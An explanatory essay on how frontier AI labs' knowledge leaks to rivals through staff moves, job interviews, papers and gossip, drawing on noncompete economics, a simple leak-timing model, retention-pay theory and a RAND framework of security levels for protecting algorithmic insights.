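# Hiring, Job Changes and Published Papers as Leaks of Frontier AI Knowledge

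## What a frontier AI lab knows and how its staff can carry it out

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's superintelligence group, train the most capable AI models. They spend billions of dollars learning how to build stronger models, and their staff know much of what the labs have learned. Staff can pass this knowledge to other labs when they change employers, interview for jobs, write papers or talk to friends at rival labs.

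A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word over a huge body of text, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Post-training then uses human ratings or trial and error on tasks to make the model useful. The amount of calculation involved is called training compute, and training the largest models takes a great many specialised chips running for months.

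### Five kinds of knowledge

A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Nobody could memorize them. *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, a 2025 essay by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, uses a model with a trillion weights as a cautious example. Its file would take up a few terabytes, and writing out the numbers at one a second would take about 32,000 years. Hardly anyone needs direct access to the file, because even researchers can do nearly all their work by querying the model through software. Weights also become outdated quickly. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a combined index of benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a free model would match a stolen copy of the world's best model about four months later.

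An algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to train or run a model better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses the term for everything from a new model design to a better way of cleaning training text. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others fit in a couple of sentences. Important insights can be short. The transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in March 2025 of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*.

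*Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, estimates that thousands of people across all the labs have access to the most important secrets. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens at any one lab need the implementation details of a given breakthrough. An insight loses its value when something better replaces it or another lab finds it independently, which can take from weeks to years, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Until then, it improves every model its holder trains, whereas stolen weights provide only one model.

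Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgment that people pick up by doing the work and find hard to write down. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* collects remarks that illustrate this from the OpenAI team that trained the model. Asked how often the run looked really bad and then turned out fine, the team answered, "Probably about half the time." One fault crashed the run only once every hundred or every thousand steps, which made it easy to dismiss, but the team was disciplined enough not to. Newcomers can't learn from a memo which half of the alarming curves to ignore. The people who were there have that knowledge, and they take it with them when they change jobs.

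But this judgment can stop being scarce, because labs build it into later tools. After GPT-4.5, OpenAI could have retrained the older GPT-4 with far fewer people, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

Labs also know what did not work. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck writes that OpenAI staff probably knew well before outsiders that scaling up trial-and-error training on long, multi-step tasks would not by itself produce enormous gains. The teams that ran the failed experiments know the details, and a single person can easily remember the main conclusion that an approach isn't worth trying. This knowledge is worth money because most of the compute that AI labs buy goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It is harder to judge how long the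 knowledge stays useful. Some methods, including the transformer, give larger gains as training compute grows, so a method's failure on a small model may be weak evidence about how it would perform on a large one two years later.

The last kind of knowledge is a lab's plans, meaning what it will release and when, which line of research it is betting on, and how good its unreleased model is. Managers know most of this and many staff know some of it. Anyone can carry it out in memory, but it is useful only until the announcement. Buck estimates that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, quiet for ten months. Competition has since pushed companies to release sooner. Taking all private information together, Buck guesses that working inside a lab is currently about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That guess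 concerns information useful for making AI safe, and a rival that wanted to build the same model might value the access quite differently.

### How it gets out

An invented example makes the channels easier to compare. Suppose a lab discovers that a model learns more from the same text if the hardest tenth of the documents are repeated near the end of training, as long as the training program starts making smaller adjustments to the weights just before that. This "second pass" cuts the compute needed for a given level of skill by a quarter. The idea can be stated in one sentence, but the team behind it also knows how to score documents for difficulty, exactly when to shrink the adjustments, and that two obvious variants make the model worse. The team also knows that the trick does nothing on small models, which is why people elsewhere who tried something similar gave up. A rival might learn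 that such a saving is possible, roughly how it works, or exactly how it works.

If a member of that team takes a job with the rival, the rival can learn exactly how. Trade-secret law requires the employee to leave the code behind, but someone who has built the second pass once can build it again and help fix problems with the rival's version. A colleague from another part of the lab might bring only a one-sentence description. Labs do practise some compartmentalisation, limiting knowledge to the staff who need it, but Buck estimates that an ordinary technical employee's knowledge is still more than halfway from a well-connected outsider's to the chief executive's. Employees can also leak knowledge without intending any harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees often fail to recognise that what they know is proprietary, and someone who has worked with the second pass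 for a year may think of it as the ordinary way to train a model.

A job interview is shorter, but the candidate wants to impress. A member of the team who is asked about a hard problem they solved might mention getting a lot out of repeated data late in a training run, and feel that they had given nothing away. The rival would then know roughly how the team solved it. A good follow-up question could bring out that the effect appears only in large models, which might help the rival even more, because it would know not to trust a small test. The closest thing in the security literature is elicitation, a friendly conversation that one party steers to draw out information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially exposed to it, since their culture values open discussion and the line between publishable and protected details is blurry. The 20 experts they consulted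 ranked human routes of this sort as the top concern, but the ranking rests mostly on their judgment, and nobody has counted how many secrets are lost through interviews.

A published paper can contain the whole recipe, and every rival gets it on the same day. How much it reveals depends on whether the researchers include, for example, the full schedule for the second pass or just a graph of the savings. They would probably leave out the failed variants. The nearest competitors may also learn very little from a paper. In 2022 DeepMind published its Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. According to Buck, people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the result, and the paper mattered to developers who were further behind. Until a few years ago labs published most of their advances, but by 2024 the leading ones had stopped,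 as Aschenbrenner describes in Situational Awareness.

A public demonstration reveals only what outsiders can observe. The second pass would be nearly invisible, because customers would notice a better or cheaper model, but a rival could not tell whether the cause was a trick, better data or more chips. By contrast, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, anyone could see that a model did better on hard problems if it worked through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Several labs had their own versions within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, where one runner's success showed others that the effort was worth making. It also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its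 release, using limited public information.

Staff also gossip with friends. Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, complains of people gabbing at San Francisco parties, and Buck often gets "great gossip about one AI company" from friends at another. A rumour about the second pass might come out as "they're repeating the hard data". From that, the listener learns at best roughly how the second pass is done, and can check it only by running an expensive experiment. Some knowledge also doesn't spread through gossip. Buck has heard, for example, that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the method behind o1.

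### Why so few people have the experience

Almost anyone with a computer can train a small model, but there are few very large runs to learn from. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said that until recently only three, four or maybe five companies could produce frontier models. Each does only a few big pretraining runs a year, according to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. If five companies did three runs each, there would be fifteen chances a year worldwide to learn the job, all inside competing companies.

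The job also keeps changing. Training compute for frontier models has grown roughly fivefold a year, so a researcher who has been away for two years has worked only on runs about a twenty-fifth the size of today's. OpenAI could not train GPT-4.5 on the systems it had used for GPT-4. It had to spread the run over several clusters of chips, which brought new kinds of failure.

Labs therefore compete for individual researchers. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days after that news, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* says such people are valuable because they can judge which ideas to pursue, have run very large experiments, and attract other scientists. Companies are automating more and more of AI research, which for now seems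 to have made the few people who can direct it more valuable.

### What a lead is

A lab's lead is the number of months a rival would need to match what the lab can do today. Brundage judged in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large general-purpose language models, the main area of competition. People usually measure a lead by comparing the dates on which two companies' released models reach the same score. This misses whatever a lab is holding back, so its true lead may be longer.

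Leaks can shorten a lead only so far, because a company that learned every detail of a rival's new model on release day would still have to train its own. Epoch AI estimates that training would take roughly three months, in addition to the time needed to find out what works. Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, although a separate Epoch AI analysis finds that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Rivals can copy post-training techniques more quickly because they can apply them to a model they already have.

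The length of a lead matters most if AI starts to speed up AI research. Suppose a lab's models double the pace of its research. A two-month lead then gives it time for four months' worth of progress at the old pace, which a rival might still make up. An eighteen-month lead gives it time for three years' worth, and if the pace keeps rising, the gap in what the two companies can build widens further. One company could then pull away from all the others for good. Buck adds that a lab confident of being well ahead would feel less pressure to release its models, so its rivals would have less to learn from. A leak in the middle of those eighteen months would undo part of the gain. Aschenbrenner makes a related point about the United States and China in Situational Awareness: a lead of one or two years leaves time to make very powerful systems safe, while one or two months means a headlong race.

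The first dispute is therefore whether leaks keep every lead short. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because people can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. Aschenbrenner thinks labs can protect these secrets, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection that labs could adopt.

The second dispute is whether secrecy drives researchers away from a lab. Brundage warns that security measures could annoy them so much that they leave for a nearby competitor, taking with them the knowledge the measures were meant to protect. It is not obvious that they would. Axios does not include freedom to publish in its list of what top researchers weigh when they choose an employer. It lists money, computing power, the company's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use that power responsibly.

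## The case that staff movement and papers keep every lead short

Economists and legal scholars worked out most of this case before anyone trained a large language model. They wanted to know why companies struggle to keep their discoveries to themselves, and why Silicon Valley seemed to benefit from this. People who doubt that an AI lab can hold a long lead are mostly applying the same reasoning to a much smaller workforce.

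### Why knowledge is hard to own

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why information is hard to treat as property. Copying it costs almost nothing, so a company that sells a secret to one buyer creates a competitor who can sell it to everyone else. Buyers also can't judge what a secret is worth before hearing it, and after hearing it they have no reason to pay.

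A company can avoid both problems by using the discovery itself instead of selling it. Arrow thought this would only partly work, because using information productively reveals some of it and staff who move between firms spread it. Stronger property rights would not fix this, because it is very hard to define a piece of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar information.

A lab that found the hypothetical "second pass" trick, which repeats hard documents late in a training run, couldn't easily sell it, because a rival can't decide what to pay without learning what the trick is. But the rival can hire someone who built it, and then it only has to set a salary, which companies do every day. The job market therefore avoids the obstacle that Arrow thought would cripple a market in secrets, though Arrow doesn't draw this conclusion himself.

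His paper is pure theory, with no estimate of how fast any of this happens. For that, later scholars turned to Silicon Valley.

### Silicon Valley and Route 128

In 1965 the technology companies along Route 128, outside Boston, employed about three times as many people as those in Silicon Valley. By 1975 Silicon Valley was about 15% ahead, and over the next fifteen years it created three times as many new technology jobs as Route 128. AnnaLee Saxenian's 1994 book *Regional Advantage* attributed much of the difference to job-hopping. During the 1970s, turnover at the Valley's electronics firms averaged more than 35% a year. As one engineer told Saxenian about changing employers, "You just drove off in another direction on Monday morning." Around Boston, people expected to spend a career at one company, and hardly anyone left a large firm for a start-up.

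In Saxenian's account, people who changed jobs took their know-how with them, so Silicon Valley firms kept learning from each other, while each Boston firm had to learn mostly from its own work. Intel co-founder Robert Noyce wrote in 1982 of "the mobility of our personnel, which quickly diffuses knowledge of new techniques".

Saxenian explained the job-hopping by culture. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, accepted the history but thought the law came before the culture. Massachusetts courts generally enforced noncompetes, and California's did not. A noncompete is a contract term that bars an employee from working for a competitor after leaving. Trade-secret law was about the same in both states, so it could not explain the difference. Gilson also thought trade-secret law did little to stop people who took only what they remembered, because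 courts have trouble telling an employer's secret from an employee's ordinary skill.

With a noncompete, the old employer does not have to prove that anyone disclosed anything. The agreement keeps the engineer away from competitors, typically for one or two years. Gilson argued that technical knowledge more than a year or two old probably has little competitive value, so by the time the engineer starts the new job there is little worth leaking.

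A firm does best if it can keep its own staff while hiring everyone else's, and early Silicon Valley employers did take leavers to court. They accepted job-hopping only after the lawsuits failed. Gilson argues that companies could never have agreed among themselves to let staff leave freely, since each would have been tempted to cheat. California's ban on noncompete agreements settled the matter by accident, as it dates from the 1870s. As late as 1997, the software company Informix sued eleven programmers who had left for Oracle, and Oracle replied with an advertisement that advised Informix to "Hire programmers not lawyers".

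OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so this history is close to their own situation. But it is seriously limited as evidence about leaks, because Gilson mostly infers that knowledge flowed between firms from the fact that people moved and the region grew. The two regions Gilson compares also differed in many other ways, including how their companies were organised and where their early funding came from.

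### What the tests measured

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, checked whether the job-hopping was real, since evidence had been scarce. They used monthly records for the 20 largest metropolitan areas from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry did change employers more often than their counterparts in computer clusters in other states. The economists had no direct evidence that the ban on noncompetes was responsible, and they could not rule out Saxenian's explanation, local culture.

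The survey follows each person for at most 18 months, and it records changes of employer but not what the person knew. Fallick and colleagues also thought job-hopping mattered for a different reason, that it moves talent and resources towards the firms with the best innovations. If researchers move to whichever lab is ahead, their movement might lengthen its lead, even while a few people who leave take its secrets with them.

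*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) studies a legal change that was closer to an experiment. Michigan had banned noncompetes since 1905. In March 1985 its legislature repealed the ban as part of an antitrust reform, apparently without meaning to. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis never mention noncompetes, and a Michigan lawyer recalled, "We backed our way into it." If nobody was lobbying for the change, any later drop in job moves was probably an effect of the law rather than a cause of it.

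They took 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change, either in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce noncompetes, and followed their patents up to 2006. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer, and found 27,478 moves within a state. They then compared the change in Michigan with the change in the other ten states, which removes any trend that affected all the states alike, such as a national boom in hiring.

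According to this 2008 draft, the new law made Michigan inventors outside the car industry 19.8% less likely to move, relative to inventors in the comparison states. Michigan's raw rate levelled off during the 1980s, rather than falling, while the rate elsewhere kept climbing. It then jumped in the late 1990s, which the same lawyer blamed on judges who "got sick of noncompetes". *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, the version published in 2009, also concludes that enforcement reduces mobility.

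Inventors one standard deviation more specialised than average were a further 12.4% less likely to move. Marx and colleagues give the example of a C++ programmer, who can find work in an unrelated industry without breaking a noncompete, and a speech recognition scientist, whose outside offers are more likely to come from competitors. Someone who knows how to run a frontier training run is at least as dependent on competitors for offers as the speech recognition scientist. So California's ban probably frees more movement among AI researchers than the Michigan average suggests.

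But a job change doesn't show that knowledge reached the new employer. The patent records don't show whether an inventor quit or was fired, and they miss any job between two patents. They are also public, so the study tracks people through discoveries that anyone could read about. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016), another analysis of the Michigan repeal, comes a little closer to measuring the movement of knowledge. After 1985 the state's technical workers became more likely to switch industries, those who switched earned less, and fewer people moved into new types of jobs. That pattern might result from less knowledge passing between competitors, or simply from people ending up in jobs where their old skills were less useful.

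The studies support the claim that banning noncompetes makes people change employers more often. The further claim that they carry enough knowledge with them to close a gap between competitors rests on Arrow's reasoning and on what people in the industry report.

### How long a secret might last

Some arithmetic helps to show why people find the claim plausible anyway. The following model is an illustration, and its inputs are invented.

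Suppose n people at a lab know an idea. Each year a share r of them leaves for rival labs, and the chance that a leaver's new lab uses the idea is p. On average the idea leaks n·r·p times a year. If departures are random and occur at a steady rate, the mean wait for the first leak is 1/(n·r·p) years. In the table, r is 5% and p is 0.5. The last column adds three months for the rival to train a model, roughly Epoch AI's estimate.

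| People who know the idea | Expected leaks per year | Mean wait for the first leak | Chance of a leak within a year | Mean wait plus training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 4 years | 22% | 4 years 3 months |
| 50 | 1.25 | about 10 months | 71% | about 13 months |
| 200 | 5 | 2.4 months | 99% | about 5 months |

If only 5% of staff leave each year, a secret shared by 200 people lasts a few months. At 35% turnover, the rate in Silicon Valley in the 1970s, a secret shared by ten people would last about seven months if everyone who left went to a rival.

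The model also gives a rough estimate of how much noncompetes could delay leaks. If they cut r by the 19.8% in the Michigan draft, the mean wait for an idea that 50 people know would rise from about ten months to twelve. Making every leaver sit out a year would have a much larger effect, because it adds twelve months to the wait however many people know the idea. For 200 people, the first leak would come after about 14 months instead of 2.4. This is why Gilson put so much weight on the delay, which a California lab cannot impose with a noncompete.

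Several of the model's assumptions could fail. For example, it treats departures as independent, but researchers often leave in groups, to follow a manager or start a company. If the 50 people left only in groups of five, at the same 5% a year, a group would depart once every two years on average. The mean wait for the first leak would be about two years instead of ten months, even if five people together were almost certain to get the idea adopted. But the rival that hired the group would get nearly everything at once.

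The calculation also assumes that one departing employee can pass on the whole secret. That is reasonable for an insight that fits in a sentence or two, but much less so for tacit knowledge spread over a team. If a rival needed three people who each knew a different part, the mean wait would at least triple, and it would grow further if the three went to different labs. The value of p matters just as much, because a new employer might ignore the newcomer's advice or lack the chips to test it. With p at 0.1 instead of 0.5, fifty people keep the secret for four years.

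Other errors work in the opposite direction. Rivals try to recruit the people who know the most, so r could be well above average for those people, though the lab will also pay more to keep them and it's hard to say which effect is larger. After the first leak, a second lab's staff also know the idea, so a third lab has more people it could hire to learn it. None of this includes interviews, gossip or papers.

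A paper spreads knowledge without anyone changing jobs, and rivals can learn what it contains as soon as it is published. Staff who move then carry whatever it leaves out. People who think leads must stay short tend to see each channel as making up for what the other misses, so that a lab that stops publishing still leaks knowledge through the staff who leave.

### The same argument from inside the industry

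A Google researcher made this argument in a 2023 internal memo, which leaked and which SemiAnalysis' *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* reproduces in full. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau. Sernau wrote that researchers were leaving Google for other companies so regularly that Google should assume those companies knew everything it knew. He also considered whether Google should stop sharing its work, as OpenAI already had, and answered that "secrecy is a moot point" until Google reduced these departures.

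The memo has no figures on departures. SemiAnalysis said it disagreed with the document, as did other researchers it asked. Most of the memo is about a second way a lead can disappear. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in March 2023, and within weeks outsiders were adapting it for a few hundred dollars each time, building on what others had published. Sernau expected free models to overtake both Google and OpenAI. That hasn't happened at the frontier, though free models have stayed close behind.

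Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, made a similar argument in early 2026. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, he doubts that any company will have a technology "that no other company has access to", mainly because researchers keep changing labs. He also gives an example of knowledge spreading through papers, without any hiring. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes technical reports that describe how its models work, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, trained its Kimi model with the same architecture. Raschka thinks DeepSeek's rivals caught up by using its ideas, not because DeepSeek got worse. He expects the labs to keep leapfrogging each other, with the newest model usually the best.

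By August 2026 the labs were hiring from one another so much that Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* described frontier AI as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem". Some people return to a lab they had left, and they can carry knowledge in both directions. Barret Zoph, for example, left the start-up Thinking Machines in January 2026, rejoined OpenAI, and by June was leaving OpenAI for a second time, Axios reports.

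A company may also try to learn things from people it never hires. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires. If that is true, a count of people who changed jobs would understate the leak.

Even on Raschka's view, a lab can be ahead, because he expects companies to share the same ideas but differ in the money and hardware they have to carry them out. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, agreed in the same conversation that ideas move freely, but thought that human effort and organisational culture hold labs back. Anthropic, for example, bet heavily on coding and seemed to Lambert the least chaotic of the labs. A rival with the same knowledge could therefore be slower to use it.

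The view is most defensible when limited to leads in knowledge. Such a lead will probably not last long, but a lab with twice as many chips as anyone else might stay ahead for a long time.

### Who welcomes this and who fears it

People who accept this case still disagree about whether short leads are good. The California Legislature, in its findings on noncompetes, credits the state's ban on them with "fueling competition, entrepreneurship, innovation, job and wage growth", among other things. Sernau wanted Google to give up some control by publishing the weights of its smaller models and learning from what outsiders did with them. People who worry that one company could end up with all the power that advanced AI brings may see several labs a few months apart as about the best outcome available.

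The scholars who started the argument were more cautious. Arrow thought that once a discovery exists, everyone should have it for free, but that people would then have little reason to pay for the next one. Gilson likewise advised other states to weigh what their industries would gain from leaks against the weaker incentive to innovate. AI labs still spend billions on research that leaks, so the incentive has evidently survived so far. It might not survive if ideas stayed useful for only a few weeks.

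Others accept the same facts and find them alarming. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or two would leave time for safety work, so he has good reason to fear that secrets last only months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has drawn up a list of policy options that includes making algorithmic secrets hard to steal, tracking important AI researchers, and the more familiar proposal of protecting model weights. Tracking researchers makes sense if they take secrets with them when they change jobs, but a government that tracked them would interfere with the free movement that California's legislature wants to protect.

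To make secrets last longer, a lab has to lower n, r or p. Higher pay can lower r, but rivals can raise their offers too, and p depends largely on what the new employer does. A lab has most control over n, which it can lower through compartmentalisation. Cutting n from 200 to 10 would make the mean wait twenty times as long.

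## The case that a lab can keep the knowledge that matters

A lab can try to keep an idea to itself by paying the people who know it to stay, and by limiting how many people know it. Economists worked out in the 1980s the conditions under which paying people to stay should succeed. Security specialists recommend telling fewer people, and OpenAI has adopted a version of this. A newer argument is that AI systems will soon do so much of the research that a lab will need to share each idea with only a handful of humans. All of this depends on how many people know a secret, because a lab can afford to keep two people much more easily than fifty.

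### Outbidding the rival

Pakes and Nitzan (1983), in *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel, Research Employment*, asked how a company should pay a scientist who may later take what they learned to a rival business. In their theory, the scientist leaves only if the rival gains more from the knowledge than the current employer loses. If the employer would lose more than the rival would gain, it can always make the better offer.

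There is good reason to expect the employer to have more to lose than a rival has to gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab earns $100 million from something only it can do. If a rival learns how, the two have to compete on price, and each earns $30 million. The lab has lost $70 million and the rival has gained $30 million, while most of the $40 million difference goes to customers through lower prices. The rival would lose money by offering the scientist more than $30 million. The lab can offer slightly more than that and still keep almost $70 million, instead of the $30 million it would earn if the scientist left.

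Pakes and Nitzan also considered how this affects the original contract. The employer knows from the start that it will have to pay more once the scientist knows something valuable, so it can offer less in the early years and more later. A scientist who expects the later raise will accept. Company shares that an employee forfeits by leaving early shift pay to later years in much the same way.

Sometimes the rival does gain more. The "second pass" trick from the earlier example cuts the compute needed for training by a quarter, so it would save $500 million a year for a lab that spends $2 billion on training and $2.5 billion for one that spends $10 billion. If the smaller lab invented it, the larger one could probably hire the inventor, unless the smaller lab expected to lose more than $2.5 billion from tougher competition if the larger lab had the trick too.

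The theory can also fail when several labs already compete. Suppose the scientist joins a newcomer, which gains 3. The scientist's old employer loses only 2, and two other labs, which never knew the secret, lose 2.5 each because the newcomer takes their customers too. The three established labs would lose 7 in total, but the employer won't pay more than 2 to keep the scientist and the newcomer can offer up to 3, so the scientist leaves. Frontier labs seem closer to this case than to that of a single leader that would bear the whole loss, because several companies are only a few months apart.

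But the biggest problem is that many people may know the same secret. If 50 staff know it in the earlier example, where the leader would lose 7, the leader has to match an offer of 3 for all 50, because the rival can approach any of them and needs only one. That costs 150, or $1.5 billion, to prevent a loss of $70 million. In general, outbidding works only if the number of people who know the secret is smaller than the leader's loss divided by the rival's gain. In this example that ratio is 7/3, so the leader can afford to keep at most two people.

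The leader could wait and match only the offers that people receive. This might work for a while, since recruiting takes time and a rival may give up after a few refusals. But staff would soon notice that an outside offer brings a large raise, and they would seek one. The leader also can't pay its rivals to stop recruiting, because US antitrust law generally forbids such deals.

Loyalty can greatly increase the number of researchers a lab can keep. If each researcher would move only for a raise of 2 over their current pay, the leader has to add 1 per person to keep them, and it can afford to keep six people instead of two. If they would move only for a raise of more than 3, all 50 stay at their current pay. So a lab may keep its secrets mainly because people like working there. In that case, making the work less pleasant would also make the secrets harder to keep.

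Outbidding rivals also becomes cheaper if the lab splits up its knowledge. If it has 20 secrets like the one above, it could lose 140 in total. When the same 50 people know all of them, a rival could offer any one of those people up to 60, and the lab would have to spend 3,000 to match that for everyone. If only two people know each secret, and nobody knows more than one, the lab has 40 people to keep at 3 each, which costs 120, less than the 140 it could lose. A lab that wants to pay people to stay therefore has to compartmentalise first.

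### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

The RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contains a detailed plan for keeping important knowledge inside a lab. It extends an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights, which are easier to protect. A lab can keep weights on a small number of servers, and the earlier framework bars staff from storing them on laptops from the second of its five security levels. Nobody could do research if ideas were confined in the same way. A training method exists in code, design documents, chat messages, slides for managers and the memories of everyone who worked on it. The lab has to protect the method in all of these places and reduce how many there are.

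A thief also needs very little access. A photograph of the right page of code might be enough, even though a photograph of a screen full of weights is useless. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of them from the earlier framework. The six they added include reading over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees. They also found no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal, so a lab can't solve the problem by guarding only its largest projects.

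### Five levels of protection

They describe five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. A lab at any level also needs everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of added measures | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Software that detects break-ins on important devices; private copies of AI models for internal tests | Very small |
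| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; encrypted devices; security training; exit procedures for leavers | Very small |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments with codewords and separate nondisclosure agreements; no personal devices or removable drives; software that flags unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
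| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year and up to $10 million, such as many intelligence agencies can field | Networks with no outside connection; two people needed to open the most sensitive material; reviews of publications and social media; reporting of personal relationships | Likely to change how the whole lab works |
| 5 | A thousand experts with several years and up to $1 billion | Nobody works in two of the top compartments; no remote work on protected insights; travel restrictions; government-style vetting; housing on site | Severe, with no exceptions even when systems are down |

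Much of this would do little to stop a researcher who resigns and returns the laptop from using what they remember at a competitor. An exit interview can remind departing researchers what they promised to keep secret, but they will still know it. Compartments limit what they can take by limiting what they learn in the first place. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted strongly agreed that protecting insights requires sophisticated compartments. They also thought that even the weakest class of attacker could plausibly learn secrets from former employees.

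At level two, compartmentalisation is mostly a habit of sharing information only with the teams that need it. At level three, the lab writes down what the compartments are and who belongs to each, and monitors what passes between them. At level four, encryption and the operating system separate the compartments, so even an administrator in one can't read files in another.

The level-five rule against belonging to two top compartments would be very awkward for AI research, because somebody has to know about the training data, the model design and the schedule to decide how they fit together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest organising the work so that few people need such broad access, though those few would be the people a rival most wants to hire.

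They also warn that labs can't put the higher levels in place quickly. Secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to set up, and some measures may need government help, so a lab that waits until it has something worth protecting at level five will probably be too late.

### What secrecy costs in speed

Suppose the lab in the second-pass example told only ten people about it. The team that adjusts the model after pretraining might notice that it behaves oddly on certain topics, and spend weeks looking for a cause that any of the ten could have named in a minute. Another group might rerun the two variants that the original team already knows make the model worse. Every restriction on who knows what can cause this kind of waste, and repeating experiments is expensive in a field where they use most of the compute.

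Nobody has measured how much security measures slow research. The 20 experts in the RAND study were sharply divided over measures that hurt productivity. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would slow work, but they disagreed about whether protecting any particular lab's secrets was worth the disruption. Only one participant had expertise in AI research, and most of the others were security specialists, so the panel is probably more reliable on how to prevent theft than on how security affects research.

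A lab could gain a lot from secrecy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that missed a year of progress would need almost three times as much compute to keep up. But the estimate covers the whole field, during a period when labs published most of their advances. A single lab's secrets would account for only part of that progress, and rivals would discover some of those secrets independently.

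The research slowdown from secrecy is easier to express in months. A lab that slows its research by 10% loses 1.2 months of progress each year, so it benefits overall if secrecy sets its rivals back by more than that. At 30%, it loses 3.6 months a year, roughly the whole lead that Brundage thought any company had in 2025. Secrecy would then have to set rivals back by several months every year just to maintain the lab's relative position.

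In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that American labs would clearly do better to advance at 90% of their current speed and keep their secrets than to advance at full speed and have everything stolen. This comparison overstates the benefit of secrecy, because a rival that steals an idea still needs months to test it and train a model with it. Aschenbrenner was also thinking about competition with China. He recognised that a 10% slowdown might hurt an individual lab if its competitors didn't slow down too, so he wanted every American lab to accept the slowdown. His argument doesn't help a lab whose main worry is another American lab.

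He had a better argument that companies can keep even secrets that can be explained quickly. People in quantitative trading had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage, yet firms such as Jane Street keep theirs. Situational Awareness proposed that labs likewise vet, separate and closely monitor the few dozen people who need the details of a breakthrough.

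The comparison with trading firms is encouraging but incomplete. Many of these firms use noncompetes that pay departing employees to stay away from competitors for months, but California labs can't enforce noncompetes. Trading firms also don't always keep their secrets. In April 2024, Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium, alleging that two traders who moved there had taken a valuable strategy.

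Aschenbrenner also drew on the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and most of them resisted because secrecy went against their scientific instincts. They eventually kept quiet about Enrico Fermi's finding that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists wrongly ruled graphite out and relied on scarce heavy water instead. So scientists used to openness can keep an important result secret. However, Fermi's colleagues were not getting job offers from Germany, as AI researchers do from rival labs.

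### Secrecy at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2024 Aschenbrenner saw almost no vetting of staff or separation between them at the labs. OpenAI, at least, has since become much stricter. Most of the public details of this change come from a July 2025 Financial Times report that other outlets summarised, so the accounts below are not independent of one another.

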